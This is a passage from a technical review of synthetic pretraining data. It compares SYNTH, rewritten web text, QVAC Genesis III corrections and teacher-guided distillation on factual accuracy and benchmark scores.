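In their attempted answers, OLMoE gave 10,581 supported facts and 2,459 contradicted ones, while the SYNTH student gave 960 and 596. SYNTH's refusal examples clearly had some effect, since the student gave far fewer wrong facts in total, but a user couldn't rely on the answers it did give. OLMoE's broader training text probably explains most of the difference, because grounding taught the SYNTH student only the subjects its developers chose.

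The confidence symbols in the students' traces were only loosely related to accuracy. When the larger student's trace contained mostly confident symbols, the article supported 50% of the facts in its reply, compared with 41% when the symbols were mostly uncertain. The gap was 4 points for the 600-million-parameter student and 10 points for one about half that size. The 56-million-parameter student showed no gap, although it wrote slightly less when its trace was uncertain. The link may be weak partly because the teacher chose the symbols while it could see the passages, so they could not reflect which facts a particular student would later remember.

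### SYNTH against human text

The SYNTH team also trained two versions of the 600-million-parameter model on human-written text, with the same architecture and number of training steps. One trained on English Wikipedia for about 17 passes, and the other on a collection of educational PDFs for just over one. Neither could give valid multiple-choice answers, so they fine-tuned the two models on conversations and exam questions.

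| Pretraining text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

Wikipedia was also SYNTH's main source, so the SYNTH student's lead over the Wikipedia student can't come from more accurate facts. A hundred differently worded questions about a passage may teach more than repeated readings of it. Format probably matters too. The human-text students stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, which suggests the fine-tuning had not taught them to use what they had read.

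The team also retrained the SYNTH student without reasoning traces, keeping the questions, answers and number of tokens the same. The student's average on five tests of factual recall fell by only 0.5 points, but its score fell by 9.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by 10.0 points on questions about nuclear engineering. The student therefore seems to have learned its facts from the answers, while the traces helped it use them. The team trained each version only once, so small differences mean little.

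An outside comparison was less favourable to SYNTH. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 English benchmarks. They also had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in several formats.

| Training text | On its own | Half mixed with web text |
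|---|---|---|
| DCLM (filtered web text) | 13.77 | – |
| Cosmopedia | 10.33 | – |
| SYNTH | 10.03 | – |
| Web pages rewritten as maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Web pages rewritten as tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Web pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

SYNTH had some disadvantages in this test. The students saw only about a quarter of the corpus, and a fifth of SYNTH is not in English. The benchmarks also scored plain text continuations after three worked examples, while SYNTH consists of questions with reasoning traces. These tests may therefore have put SYNTH's format at a disadvantage, whereas the SYNTH team's own tests favoured it.

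Rewriting improved scores on knowledge and reading tests but not on commonsense tests. With a better rewriter, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average over 12 benchmarks, on which the best table-trained model led DCLM by 3.4 points. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts what happens next in everyday scenes, from 9.25 to 7.66. Adding original web text recovered much of the loss that purely synthetic training caused on such tests. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that rewriting loses some of the variety of natural language, and they warn that matching a benchmark's format is not the same as improving the training data.

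SmolLM2's text trained better students than a Qwen model's, with an average of 16.55 across four formats against 14.49, even though the Qwen model gave a complete problem and solution in all 1,000 samples and SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68%. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. No opening appeared more than three times in its samples, while 115 of Qwen's opened with identical text.

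### Turning wrong answers into training text

The SYNTH recipe starts from articles and does not take the student's mistakes into account. *QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-billion-token science and technology corpus that builds on a small model's mistakes. The teacher, QwQ-32B, writes a four-choice question and its answer from a web passage, and a small Qwen model then tries to answer the question.

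If the small model answers correctly, the teacher explains why the correct choice works and why each of the others fails. If the answer is wrong or unclear, the teacher infers from it what probably went wrong and writes a correction. Each text includes the whole question, so it makes sense by itself.

To test the corpus, Vitabile and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch. They compared each part of the corpus with Cosmopedia-v2, which they repeated four times to reach a similar number of tokens. The "valid" column gives the share of responses to MMLU's science questions that contained one clear answer. Responses without one counted as wrong.

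| Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU science | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia-v2 | 20.6% | 21.0% | 20.4% | 72.7% |
| Corrections of wrong answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 78.1% |
| Explanations of every choice | 47.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 99.5% |

Much of the gain on MMLU comes from giving valid answers more often. Among valid answers, the three students were right about 28%, 30% and 30% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best student's lead over Cosmopedia-v2 therefore shrinks from about 10 points to about 2. The gains on ARC's school science questions look more substantial. When Vitabile and colleagues trained on both parts of the corpus, the ARC-Easy score reached 51.9%, compared with 23.3% for seven passes through Cosmopedia-v2. But all the tests were multiple-choice science questions, like the training text, and there was no human-written corpus for comparison.

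The corrections, which had about a quarter fewer tokens, helped less than the explanations. Vitabile and colleagues point out that the explanations cover every choice and come from easier questions. Wrong answer keys may be another reason, because the teacher writes the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and the small model matches it on 20% of those and 60% of the rest. Questions with wrong keys then make up 40 of the 420 that lead to corrections, or about 10%, but only 10 of the 580 that lead to explanations, or about 2%. In those 40 cases, the teacher may argue that a correct answer is wrong. The researchers leave an expert check of the corpus's accuracy to future work.

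### Guidance without the teacher's writing

A teacher can also guide pretraining without writing any text. The student reads human-written documents, and the teacher supplies soft labels for each next token. As in classical distillation, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* combines the teacher's signal and the ordinary loss on the human-written text, with weights α and 1 − α. This keeps the human signal, which is lost when the teacher writes the training text.

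The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages with each of 24 teachers, and compared every student with one that had no teacher. One teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text as the student. It made the student 0.3% worse at predicting new pages from the same source, but 1.6% better at predicting text from 11 other collections, including legal documents, news and computer code. Accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose by 0.7%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student was 1.9% worse on the same source and 3.4% better on the other collections, and its benchmark accuracy rose by 0.6%.

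Transfer therefore improved even where fit to the training domain got worse. But the largest benchmark gain was only 4.3% in relative terms, or less than 2 points on an average accuracy of about 40%. The researchers also tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure, so some of the smallest gains may be due to chance.

The strongest teachers did not improve the student the most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter teacher raised it by 2.8%.

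Guidance from a teacher model can weaken skills that standard benchmarks may miss. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens with and without the teacher's guidance. The guided student generally did better on standard tests, but worse at finding a detail in a long document and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. Both tasks depend on using information in the prompt.

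Goyal and colleagues attribute the loss to cases where the student should copy a word from earlier in the document. Suppose a document says that Anna works at a gym, and later repeats "Anna works at a". The next word should be "gym", and the human text gives it a probability of 1. An imperfect teacher might give it 0.9. If the teacher's weight α is 0.5, the student's target is 0.95, and if α is 0.9, the target is 0.91. When only one word is right, the teacher adds no useful information, and its uncertainty only makes the target less accurate.

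When many words could follow, as in "I work at", the soft labels add information, which seems to make the student's attempts at a problem more varied. In another experiment, on school maths problems, guided and unguided students did about equally well on a single attempt. Given 16 attempts, the guided student solved 27% of the problems and the unguided one 23%. The teacher was a Llama model trained on far more text than either student, so some of the gain may come from that extra text.
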